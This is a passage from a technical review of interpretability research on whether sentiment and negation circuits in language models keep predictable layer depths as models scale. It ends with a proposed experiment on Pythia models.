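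There is some evidence from Qwen2.5-1.5B that the effect is more specific than general damage. A model that could no longer distinguish the names should have a logit difference near zero, but here it went from 1.37 to −1.03, a clear preference for the wrong name. However, a damaged model might also prefer the wrong name because it appears twice in the prompt and more recently, and copying a frequent, recent word takes little understanding of the sentence.

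As a control for the name-choosing task, Venkatesh ablated a random head from the middle of the network and found no harm to the model's answers. This shows that not every ablation ruins the answer, but ablating heads in layer 0 might still ruin every answer. A better control would ablate the same layer 0 heads on ordinary text and measure how much the model's general predictions worsen.

Activation patching results also make it unlikely that Qwen2.5's circuits generally sit in layer 0. In the number-comparison task that Bhardia and colleagues studied, the top heads of Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B were both about two thirds of the way through the layers. The models have 36 and 28 layers respectively, so this result fits the fraction rule well, although it comes from a different task and covers only the last token.

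### Matching whole layers between models

Another approach is to find which layers of two models represent texts most similarly, without identifying circuits. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) compares layers this way in 24 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Wolfram and Schein ran 2,048 web texts through each model and, for each text at every layer, found the ten other texts with the closest last-token vectors. The similarity of two layers is the average share of these ten neighbours that they have in common, which would be about 0.5% by chance.

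For one text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of their ten nearest neighbours. Layer 30 of the Llama model shared none with its own layer 10 but six with layer 40 of the Gemma model. Models therefore seem to pass through a similar sequence of representations, and the order is not specific to one company's design or data.

Wolfram and Schein found that the best-matching layers were close to the same relative depth in every pair of models. Their significance test is weaker evidence for the fraction rule than this suggests. If the models have $n$ and $m$ layers, with $n \ge m$, the test compares similarity inside and outside the band

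$$j \le i \le j + n - m,$$

where $i$ is a layer of the deeper model and $j$ a layer of the shallower one. One edge of the band is the input rule and the other edge is the output rule, with the fraction rule in between. Similarity was higher inside the band for every pair of models, but any of the three rules could have produced that result. The climbing example itself pairs layers at relative depths of 0.32 and 0.49.

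The rules also seem to apply to different parts of the network. Wolfram and Schein compared Llama-3.1-70B (80 layers) with Mistral-7B (32 layers). The early layers matched almost one to one, as the input rule predicts. Many middle layers of the larger model corresponded to only a few in the smaller one, and the late layers all resembled each other. Wolfram and Schein suggest that every model needs a similar number of layers to parse its input, while the more abstract processing in the middle can use however many layers are available.

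The same pattern appeared with IMDB film reviews, so the result extends to texts full of sentiment. However, sentiment may not be what determines which reviews are neighbours. In the climbing example, many of the shared neighbours at the earlier pair of layers ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Two layers could share neighbours because of features like this and still represent sentiment differently.

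Agreement between models also weakens when the texts are close together. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared the distances between sentences in 16 models, mostly using each model's second-to-last layer. Across all pairs of sentences, the distances in two models had an average correlation of about 0.53. For only the closest neighbours (0.5% of the set), the correlation was about 0.10. "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible" differ in a single word, so broad agreement between two layers is weak evidence that they agree on the distinction a sentiment circuit has to make.

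### Whether extra layers do new work

The fraction rule assumes that a deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers. It could instead use the extra layers for steps that the smaller model cannot perform. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested this by trying to predict the residual stream of Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48 layers, from that of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28. They fitted a linear map $f_{lm}$ from every layer $m$ of the small model to every layer $l$ of the large one and measured the relative error:

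$$\text{error}_{lm} = \frac{\lVert h_l^{\text{14B}} - f_{lm}(h_m^{\text{1.5B}}) \rVert}{\lVert h_l^{\text{14B}} \rVert}.$$

The error was lowest when a layer of the small model predicted the layer at the same relative depth in the large model, all the way through the network. If the large model used its later layers for new computation, no layer of the small model should predict them well. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the large model is more likely a stretched version of the small one.

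This is the most direct support for the fraction rule, and it comes from two models in one family. The error is measured over the whole vector, so a new circuit that contributes little to that vector would hardly change the error. Like other maps between models, this one can't show that the same kinds of heads perform the computation in both.

### Models with 80 layers

Csordás and colleagues ran most of their other experiments on Llama 3.1 70B, whereas most layer-by-layer evidence comes from models with at most 14 billion parameters. They skipped one layer at a time and measured the effect on later layers. Layers in the first half strongly affected later computation, both at the same token and at later tokens. Layers in the second half still mattered for predicting the next token but had almost no effect on computation at later tokens, apart from a few layers at the very top.

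When a model stores the sentiment of a phrase at a comma, heads at later tokens have to read it, so the layers that write it must be ones that affect later tokens. In an 80-layer model like this one, those should mostly be layers before 40. In GPT-2 small, the three heads that write a review's sentiment at the word "movie" are in layers 6 and 7 of 12, slightly past the middle. The corresponding step would have to come somewhat earlier in the larger model, as a fraction of its depth. This prediction is tentative because the experiments used ten school-level maths problems and no reviews.

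Csordás and colleagues also found that the model did not rely on deeper layers for harder maths problems or questions with more reasoning steps. If sentiment works the same way, the model would not need deeper layers for sarcasm than for a plain compliment. Nobody has tested this in a model of that size.

Informal probing experiments posted on a web forum suggest that the layers where concepts are most readable may not scale in proportion to a model's depth. In the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B, properties of single objects, such as whether an apple is edible, were most readable in layers 2 to 7, relations between two objects in layers 8 to 12, and four-part analogies in layers 10 to 15. In the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B, readability peaked twice for both relations and analogies, in layers 12 to 16 and again in layers 25 to 33.

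For relations, the fraction rule would move the small model's peak to layers 23 to 35, which matches the second peak. The first peak is only about four layers later than in the small model, much closer to the input rule's prediction. A researcher who reported only one peak could therefore support either rule, depending on which one they reported. The double peak also appeared in Qwen2.5-72B, another 80-layer model, but not in DeepSeek-V2.5, which has a different architecture.

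*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied how Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's 80-layer model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions. Out of 5,200 heads and MLP blocks, 45 accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect on the score of the correct letter. Head 18 in layer 24, about 30% of the way through the model, was important for moving information from the text of the correct answer to the last token, where later heads used it to find the letter.

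The study showed that the usual tools work on a model of this size, but it could not show whether circuits change depth as models grow. The 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time. The 7-billion version scored 26%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so it had no working circuit to compare. Lieberum and colleagues think the ability probably appears only in larger models because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is hard for a neural network to learn. A missing circuit in a small model may therefore reflect its training more than how many layers it has.

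### Directions that rotate between layers

*Geometric Evolution Maps*, by James Henry, covers 17 concepts, including sentiment, negation and sarcasm, in 29 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The second version, from August 2026, withdraws several claims that the first version made in May. The study left out four larger models because of memory limits.

For each concept, Henry used about 250 pairs of passages on the same topic, one expressing the concept and the other not. Language models wrote the passages. The direction for the concept at layer $l$ runs from the average last-token vector of one group to that of the other:

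$$u_l = \frac{\bar{h}_l^{+} - \bar{h}_l^{-}}{\lVert \bar{h}_l^{+} - \bar{h}_l^{-} \rVert}.$$

Henry also measured how well the two groups separate at each layer, then divided the network into regions at the low points of the resulting curve. Each region contains one peak, and a concept has an average of 2.21 regions per model.

The direction changes a great deal between the start and end of a region. The average cosine similarity between the directions at those two points was 0.285. When Henry estimated the direction at the same layer from two separate halves of the pairs, the two estimates had a cosine similarity of about 0.97. That check used the layers where the groups separate best, so estimates at the start of a region are probably noisier, but noise is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

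A concept can therefore stay readable throughout the network while the direction that represents it keeps changing. A sentiment direction from layer 8 of one model may not match the direction from a layer of another that doesn't correspond to it, even if both models represent sentiment in the same way. Henry also mentions a small pilot on steering sentiment in Qwen2.5-7B. A single fixed direction worked best in the shallow and middle regions but had almost no effect in the deep region, where a separate direction for each layer worked best. The pilot covered only one model and did not check whether the text stayed coherent under the strongest steering.

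#### A trend that depends on the region counted

Henry gave each concept a single depth using its handoff layer, the paper's term for the first layer after a region ends. A concept with several regions has several handoff layers, so its depth depends on which one is reported. The table shows how this choice affects the average depth of all 17 concepts in the smallest and largest Pythia models. Depth is the layer's number divided by the model's number of layers.

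| Region counted | Pythia-70M | Pythia-12B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallowest | 0.627 | 0.412 | −0.215 |
| Average of all regions | 0.730 | 0.681 | −0.049 |
| Highest-scoring | 0.725 | 0.874 | +0.149 |
| Deepest | 0.833 | 0.972 | +0.139 |

Concepts appear to move towards the input under the first two conventions and towards the output under the last two. The first version of the paper reported an increasing trend, which Henry has since withdrawn.

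The last row rises only because the layer number is divided by $N$, the number of layers. The deepest region always ends at the last layer, which is layer 5 of 6 in the smallest model (5/6 = 0.833) and layer 35 of 36 in the largest (35/36 = 0.972). Dividing by $N-1$ would give 1 in both cases. The fall in the first row depends almost entirely on the smallest model. Pythia-160M already has a value of 0.392, slightly below the 12-billion-parameter model's, and the values for the sizes in between go up and down.

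Sentiment had an average handoff depth of 0.717 across 23 models, among the shallowest of the 17 concepts, compared with 0.786 for sarcasm and 0.814 for negation. This order fits the idea that context takes longer to process than the feeling a word carries on its own. But the median for sentiment was 0.833, so a few models with very early values pulled the average down, and the figures use only the highest-scoring region. Henry does not break down the sentiment figures by model size, so we can't tell from them whether its depth changes as models grow.

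#### An advantage that a matched control removed

Henry expected the handoff layer to be a good place to remove a concept, because the direction seems to have settled there. To test this, Henry deleted the direction from the residual stream and measured how much separation between the two groups of passages remained at the last layer. Deleting it at the handoff layer left less separation than deleting it at the peak in 341 of 493 combinations of model and concept (69.2%).

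Handoff layers come after the peaks, so their advantage could come from depth alone. The first control compared them with another layer at a similar depth, and the handoff layers did better in 94.5% of cases, by an average of 41.9 percentage points. This comparison was unfair because Henry had deleted the direction at all of a concept's handoff layers, 2.57 on average, but at only one control layer. That control layer also matched the depth of the shallowest handoff layer, so the deletions at the other handoff layers reached much closer to the output.

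When each handoff layer was compared with one control layer matched in depth, the handoff layer won in 263 of 493 cases (53.3%), which is not significantly different from chance. Leaving out four models with unreliable measurements raised the share to 61.2%, but whether that advantage was significant depended on the models and test Henry used. The paper now attributes the original advantage mainly to depth.

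Later deletions leave the model fewer layers for self-repair, and the same bias towards them can affect any claim that a larger model's circuit has moved. The matched control also covers only the separation between groups of vectors. Henry did not test whether deleting the direction changes the text the models produce.

### Neurons shared between models

The studies above compare layers, directions or heads. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) counted the individual MLP neurons that two models share. They ran about 10 million tokens through pairs of similarly sized models from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families. They counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's closest counterpart by activation correlation.

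The number of matched neurons $R$ grew with the average number of neurons $x$ in the two models as

$$R = c\,x^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.5 \text{ to } 0.7.$$

Because $\alpha$ is below 1, larger models share more neurons in total but a smaller proportion of them. The models in the study had from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, a fiftyfold range. With an exponent of 0.6, the number of shared neurons would grow about tenfold over that range, so the proportion shared would fall to about a fifth of its original value. Untrained networks had few matches and did not show this trend.

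In larger models, the shared neurons also responded to narrower sets of contexts and shifted towards specialised domains such as code and mathematics. Dravid and colleagues explain this as competition for limited capacity. In their account, the most useful features get their own neurons, which recur across models, while the growing number of less useful features share neurons in ways specific to each model.

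If this account is right, a common feature such as the polarity of "great" is more likely to recur in a recognisable neuron than a rare one such as "hesitate" after a negation, which a neuron in GPT-2 small responds to. But the study compares models of similar size from different families, rather than following neurons from a small model to a large one, and its matching procedure ignores the layer. The trend is therefore compatible with any of the three depth rules.

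### The depth rules and sentiment

Very little of this evidence concerns sentiment, and none of the studies follows a sentiment circuit across several sizes of one model family. Applying the rules to the earlier sentiment experiments gives a mixed answer. Keeman's probes for distinguishing emotional from neutral text scored highest between layers 3 and 6 in models with 16, 32 and 42 layers. The layer 6 peak comes from a 16-layer model, so the fraction rule predicts a peak at layer 12 of 32 or layer 16 of 42. The input rule fits much better, which is consistent with the close match between early layers that Wolfram and Schein found.

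Nguyen and colleagues found heads that GPT-2 and Pythia-410M use when rewriting a review with the opposite sentiment, and comparing these heads comes closer to a test of circuits. In GPT-2, which has 12 layers, a head in layer 7 carries the requested label to the last token, and heads in layer 10 preserve the original word. For a 24-layer model, the fraction rule predicts layers 15 and 21 for these two roles, the input rule predicts layers 7 and 10, and the output rule predicts layers 19 and 22. In Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, the label heads are in layers 13 and 15, and the head that preserves the original word is in layer 17. The fraction rule is the closest for both roles. Its prediction is within two layers of the label heads but four layers too late for the preserving head, only one layer closer than the output rule.

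GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in their training data and in how they encode position, either of which could move a head by a few layers. Repeating the rewriting experiment in Pythia models with 12, 24 and 32 layers would remove both differences.

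## Tests that could refute a claim about location or reuse

A claim about location is almost impossible to refute if its terms are loose. Researchers who find an effect in layer 5 of 12 can count that layer as part of the input end, and if they find a head at an unexpected depth, they can switch to another measure of depth. To test the claim, they have to decide before running the model which layers count as the ends, how to measure depth, and which result would count against the claim.

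### What would count against each claim

If the strong boundary claim is true, and each end counts as a third of the network, the model would still respond normally to a change in sentiment even if a researcher held every component in the middle third fixed. A large loss of response would refute the claim.

Several other results would undermine the evidence for a location:

- **Component patching:** The researcher has to patch the outputs of single components, position by position, because patching the whole residual stream has its full effect at the ends of any model. If the peaks disappear under component patching, they came from the method.
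- **A baseline curve:** The same procedure on a model with random weights gives the curve to expect from the method alone. A sentiment curve of the same shape is no evidence about sentiment.
- **Text without sentiment words:** If the peak moves to the middle layers when the sentiment words are gone, the end layers were handling vocabulary.
- **Unrelated tasks:** If ablating the same components harms subject-verb agreement as much as sentiment, they are not a sentiment circuit.

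The scaling claim can be tested only on models that can do the task. It fails if a larger model can do the task without components that play the same roles as those in the smaller model. If the claim also predicts the depth of these components, it fails if they lie outside a range of layers the researcher specified beforehand.

### Consistent circuits that are not specific

Researchers usually check that removing a circuit harms the task and that the circuit alone can perform the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, added two checks. A circuit should be consistent, meaning that mostly the same parts matter from one prompt to the next, and specific, meaning that removing it harms its own task more than others.

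The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the name-choosing task, a colour-copying task and two sets of school science questions. The models were Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, and Qwen3-4B. A task's circuit consisted of the components whose importance scores ranked in the top 10% for at least half of its 1,000 prompts.

If $\Delta_A^B$ is the accuracy lost on task $A$ when the researchers ablate the circuit for task $B$, the specificity gap is

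$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B.$$

The table gives results for EAP-IG and RelP, two ways of estimating importance that approximate activation patching. Consistency is the median share of a single prompt's circuit that the task's circuit covers.

| Units | Method | Consistency | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
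| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Single MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Single MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of neurons were therefore specific to their task but changed from prompt to prompt. Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were more stable, but hardly specific to a task. For every task except Boolean logic, ablating these larger components did clearly more damage than ablating a random set with the same number of heads and MLP blocks. But ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own.

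Much of this comes from MLP blocks, which made up 14 of the 17 components shared by all six circuits in Llama-3.2-3B. The problem may therefore be smaller for the published sentiment circuits, which consist mainly of attention heads. A gap near zero can also arise when every ablation destroys nearly all of the model's accuracy. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions when they replaced outputs with their average values instead of zeros.

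These results also make overlap weaker evidence that two tasks share an algorithm. For example, the overlap that Merullo and colleagues found between two tasks in GPT-2 medium could come partly from heads needed for every task.

For claims about depth, the disagreement between the two methods matters just as much. Their circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 (shared components divided by all components in either circuit), whereas EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. EAP-IG also selected more components from the early layers than RelP did. A researcher could therefore place the same behaviour earlier or later in the same model by choosing a different method.

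### Circuits that change with the prompts

Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task fixed and varied only how common its words were. Each prompt consisted of five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model had to predict the target. Four conditions each drew their words from a different frequency band, and a fifth mixed the bands. The researchers extracted three circuits per condition in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, 75 in all. Their method, ACDC, removes a connection if doing so barely changes the output.

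In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the same band had an average overlap of 0.385, against 0.366 for circuits from different bands. The difference is small but statistically reliable. Connections found for only one band improved accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own band, which did not support the idea that the model has separate machinery for rare words. A researcher with one circuit per band might have drawn that conclusion from the overlap.

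Repeating the extraction on new prompts from the same band changed the circuit too. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits for a band. Yet in all five models, circuits were about as accurate on prompts from another extraction as on their own, with ratios between 0.990 and 1.017. Much of the apparent difference between two circuits is therefore noise from the search. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) also reports that four runs of a search for components to alter when removing hazardous knowledge produced similar but not identical rankings.

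If a sentiment study finds no functional differences between circuits, that result is weak evidence unless the study also shows that its procedure can detect such differences. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested their procedure on small transformers trained on two rules. The first token determined whether the model should copy an answer from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table. In six models, ablation confirmed that the rules depended on different components. The circuits for the two rules had an overlap of only 0.21, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

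Using the logit lens, the study also found that predictions settled 78% to 90% of the way through the network for rare words and 61% to 72% for common ones. This difference grew from about 6% of the network's depth in Pythia-70M to about 29% in Pythia-1.4B. A researcher comparing "bad" with "execrable" could mistake the delay for deeper processing of sentiment, and its growth for a circuit that moves as models get larger.

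Changes in wording can matter more than changes in vocabulary. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-2 circuits containing 5% of the model's connections on different versions of the name-choosing task. A circuit found on prompts with two people scored 0.07 for faithfulness on those prompts and −0.62 on prompts with three. A score of 1 usually means full performance, so this circuit was already poor before the wording changed. Researchers should therefore confirm that a circuit works on the prompts it was found on before testing whether it transfers.

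### Several circuits for one behaviour

In very small networks, researchers can check every possible circuit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) did this for a network with two hidden layers of three units, trained to compute XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). In that network, 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had 536 valid interpretations as a set of logic gates.

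They also worked in reverse, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places where the network could be running them. Using the same kind of swapping test that researchers use in language models, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. The standard criteria therefore did not determine which algorithm the network used or where it ran.

Larger networks had more explanations, with the median number of interpreted circuits rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. However, networks trained on two to four logic gates at once had fewer explanations than those trained on one. Language models do many tasks with the same components, so they may have fewer alternative explanations than their size suggests. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to large transformers.

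Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found one circuit for the name-choosing task in GPT-2, then looked for alternatives by repeating the search with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. With every other connection set to zero, each circuit always ranked the right name above the wrong one.

It is less clear that the intact model uses both circuits. Removing the first lowered accuracy to 46%, about the level of guessing between two names, even though more than 90% of the second circuit's connections remained. So a circuit that works when everything else is turned off may not work as a backup when another circuit is removed. The search may partly have built a working circuit instead of finding one already in use.

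*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained models and found that alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and rarer when it was confident. A sentiment experiment should therefore begin with reviews that the model classifies confidently.

### Why a successful edit is weak evidence of location

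In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the layer where a behaviour sits is the best place to change it, using facts in the 28-layer, 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. They used causal tracing, the noise-based form of activation patching, to measure how strongly each layer's MLP blocks restored each of 652 facts. Then they used ROME, which alters the weights of one MLP block, to make the model state something false, for instance that a university in Madrid is in Sweden.

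The tracing result for a fact did not predict where an edit would work. At layer 6, the usual choice for editing, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. Layer choice alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

ROME left little variation for tracing to explain, because its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. But the finding also held in settings with more variation. Across several editing methods and goals, layer choice explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing added the most when the researchers trained the model to give the true answer to the same noisy input that tracing uses.

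Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that builds up in others. On this account, tracing identifies where information passes during a run, while editing tests where a change to the weights can alter the output. Their result therefore does not show that causal tracing gives the wrong location for facts.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, showed that a successful intervention can be misleading evidence of where a concept is located. They studied truthfulness in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and used probes to choose 16 of its 1,024 heads. Adding a standard steering vector at those heads made answers more truthful, while doing the same at random heads often had no noticeable effect. But when they trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, edits at 16 random heads were often as good as edits at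 the chosen heads, and about as good as training that wasn't restricted to particular heads.

Editing just one head worked as well as the unrestricted training for five of 24 heads drawn at random, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. Amplifying head 7.5 reverses GPT-2's rewritten reviews, but by this standard that is evidence of location only if equally well-tuned changes to other heads do not have the same effect.

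More recent work suggests that the match between tracing and editing depends on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between tracing effects and edit success was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream. The LLaDA result is compatible with the findings of Hase and colleagues, who asked whether tracing a particular fact predicts the success of editing that fact. Layers with larger tracing effects can have higher edit success on average even if the tracing result for a single fact doesn't predict how well that fact can be edited.

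### A complete experiment on negated sentiment

The Pythia models are suitable for testing both claims because some differ mainly in depth and others mainly in width (the size of the residual stream).

| Model | Layers | Width | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 1,024 | Same depth as 1.4B, half the width |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 2,048 | Same width as 1.4B, two thirds of the depth |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | First prediction |
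| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | Second prediction |

The separation is not perfect, because Pythia-1B also has half as many heads per layer as Pythia-1.4B.

#### Prompts and the negation effect

The basic prompt is "I thought this film was really great. Overall, this film was". The experiment uses 40 positive and 40 negative adjectives, each a single token, with equally common words in both groups. Every adjective appears once after "really" and once after "not". The researcher uses half the adjectives to find components and the other half to test them, and repeats the split several times to measure noise from the search.

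Let $S$ be the average logit of a set of positive continuations minus that of a set of negative ones. With $+$ and $-$ for positive and negative adjectives, the negation effect is

$$N = \left[S(\text{really}, +) - S(\text{not}, +)\right] + \left[S(\text{not}, -) - S(\text{really}, -)\right].$$

If "not" changes $S$ from +3 to −3 for positive adjectives and from −3 to +3 for negative ones, $N$ is 12. If "not" instead lowers every score by 2, as a negative word might, the two brackets cancel and $N$ is 0. The test needs the negative adjectives because, with "great" alone, a component that lowers the score whenever "not" appears would look the same as one that handles negation.

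A model qualifies if "not" moves the score in the right direction for at least 80% of the adjectives in each group. If one of the three smaller models fails, the experiment can't separate the effects of depth and width and needs easier prompts.

A second set of texts, such as "We stayed until the end" and "We left before the end", has no sentiment words. For these, the effect is the difference in $S$ between the two versions.

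#### Measurements and controls

The researcher first maps the components. In each "really" prompt, they replace the output of one head or MLP block at one position with its output from the matching "not" prompt. If this changes $S$ by $e^+$ for positive adjectives and by $e^-$ for negative ones, the component's share of the negation effect is

$$D = \frac{e^- - e^+}{N}.$$

In the example above, a component with $e^+ = -3$ and $e^- = +3$ has a share of 0.5. Patching in the opposite direction shows whether the component is also necessary.

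Some components will show an effect by chance. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average, but that rule can pick out a few heads even when none matters. Patching between "really great" and "truly great", which have nearly the same sentiment, gives a stricter threshold. The map then keeps only components whose effect is larger than 99% of the effects from these patches. Versions of the models with random weights provide the baseline curve.

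The main test of location is a freeze. While the model reads each "not" prompt, the researcher holds all heads and MLP blocks in the middle third at their outputs from the matching "really" prompt. Only the first third, the last third and the residual stream can then pass on the effect of "not". The result is the share of the negation effect that remains:

$$R = \frac{N_{\text{frozen}}}{N}.$$

If $N$ falls from 12 to 3, $R$ is 0.25. For comparison, the researcher freezes random sets of the same size, made up of heads and MLP blocks from the outer thirds.

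The researcher repeats the freeze at the adjective alone to test whether the middle layers do more than move sentiment between tokens. Heads at later positions can still read the result, so a large loss would mean the middle layers help work out what "not great" means.

The last control tests specificity. The researcher ablates the components from the map and measures how much performance drops on subject-verb agreement, name-choosing and neutral negation ("The door was not open. It was"). Similar damage on neutral negation would suggest a general negation circuit. For the unrelated tasks, a reasonable threshold is a specificity gap of 15 points, which lies between the gaps Li and Subramani found for components and for neurons.

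#### Predicting the layer in a larger model

Depth is the average layer of the heads that carry negated sentiment to the last token, with each head weighted by its share $D$. The researcher measures it in Pythia-1B and writes down the predictions before looking at the two larger models. If the average is layer 9, counting from 0, the three depth rules predict:

| Rule | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-6.9B |
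|---|---|---|
| Input | 9 | 9 |
| Fraction | 13.8 | 18.6 |
| Output | 17 | 25 |

A prediction succeeds if it is within 1.5 layers of the result. This margin is small enough to distinguish the three predictions, but it is useful only if random variation between training runs is smaller. That variation can be measured across the nine versions of Pythia-410M that Trott studied. If the variation exceeds 1.5 layers, Pythia-6.9B is the better test because its predictions are further apart.

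All three rules predict the same layer for Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, since both have 24 layers. If the heads were in clearly different layers in the two models, that would mean depth alone does not determine their location, and that width may matter.

The scaling claim also requires the heads to do the same job in larger models. A researcher could classify the heads in Pythia-1B by what they read and where they write, then measure what share of the negation effect is due to heads of the same types in the larger models. The claim fails if that share is less than half the share in Pythia-1B.

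#### Decision rule

The thresholds below are partly arbitrary, but fixing them in advance prevents anyone from choosing them to suit the result. A result meets a threshold only if its whole 95% confidence interval does, and a result between the thresholds is inconclusive.

| Result | What follows |
|---|---|
| With the middle third frozen at every position, $R$ stays above 0.8 on both sets of texts | The strong boundary claim survives |
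| With the middle third frozen at the adjective alone, $R$ falls below 0.5 | The strong boundary claim fails |
| The freeze barely affects the difference between "great" and "terrible" but removes most of the negation effect | The boundary claim holds only for lexical sentiment |
| Unrelated tasks lose nearly as much accuracy as sentiment | The components are not a sentiment circuit, and their depth is not evidence about sentiment |
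| The same types of head appear in both larger models, and one rule predicts both layers | The scaling claim survives, with that depth rule |
| The same types of head appear, but no rule predicts their layers | Only the looser claim, that the algorithm stays the same, survives |
| A larger model handles negation without those types of head | The scaling claim fails for this task |

This experiment would cover plain negation in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Testing sarcasm would require separate prompts, since a model could process negation in a few layers and still need many more to recognise an insincere compliment.

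### If there is no location to find

One objection to these tests is that a task may have no single circuit to find. Chen, Jin and colleagues propose that each task has many circuits that barely overlap, because the number of possible subgraphs grows quickly with model size. If negation is spread across the whole network in this way, any layer that a search picks out will be partly arbitrary.

This reply can also be tested. A researcher could rank components by their share of the negation effect on half of the adjectives, then freeze them one after another on the other half, in ranked order and in random order. If the function is evenly spread, both orders should reduce the effect at about the same rate. If freezing the top 10 components halves the effect but halving it in random order takes 200, the function is concentrated. The random sets should have the same mix of heads and MLP blocks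 as the ranked ones, because an MLP block usually has more influence than a single head.

Existing results count against a perfectly even spread. Li and Subramani found that most task circuits did more damage when ablated than random sets of the same size and composition. But sentiment was not among their tasks, and a function can be unevenly spread and still have many alternative circuits.

Finding many alternative circuits would not rule out a stable depth, because they could all use the same layers. To test whether the depth is stable, a researcher could extract 20 circuits for negation, penalising overlap each time, and compare how their components are distributed over the layers. Similar distributions would mean that sentiment has a location even though it has no unique circuit. The two least similar circuits that Chen, Jin and colleagues found for name-choosing in GPT-2 differed substantially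 in how many connections fed the MLP blocks in the middle layers, so researchers can't assume a stable depth.

The reply does not support the strong boundary claim, because a function spread over the whole network also occupies its middle layers. The looser scaling claim, that a larger model carries out the same steps, could still be true, but researchers could no longer predict the layer.
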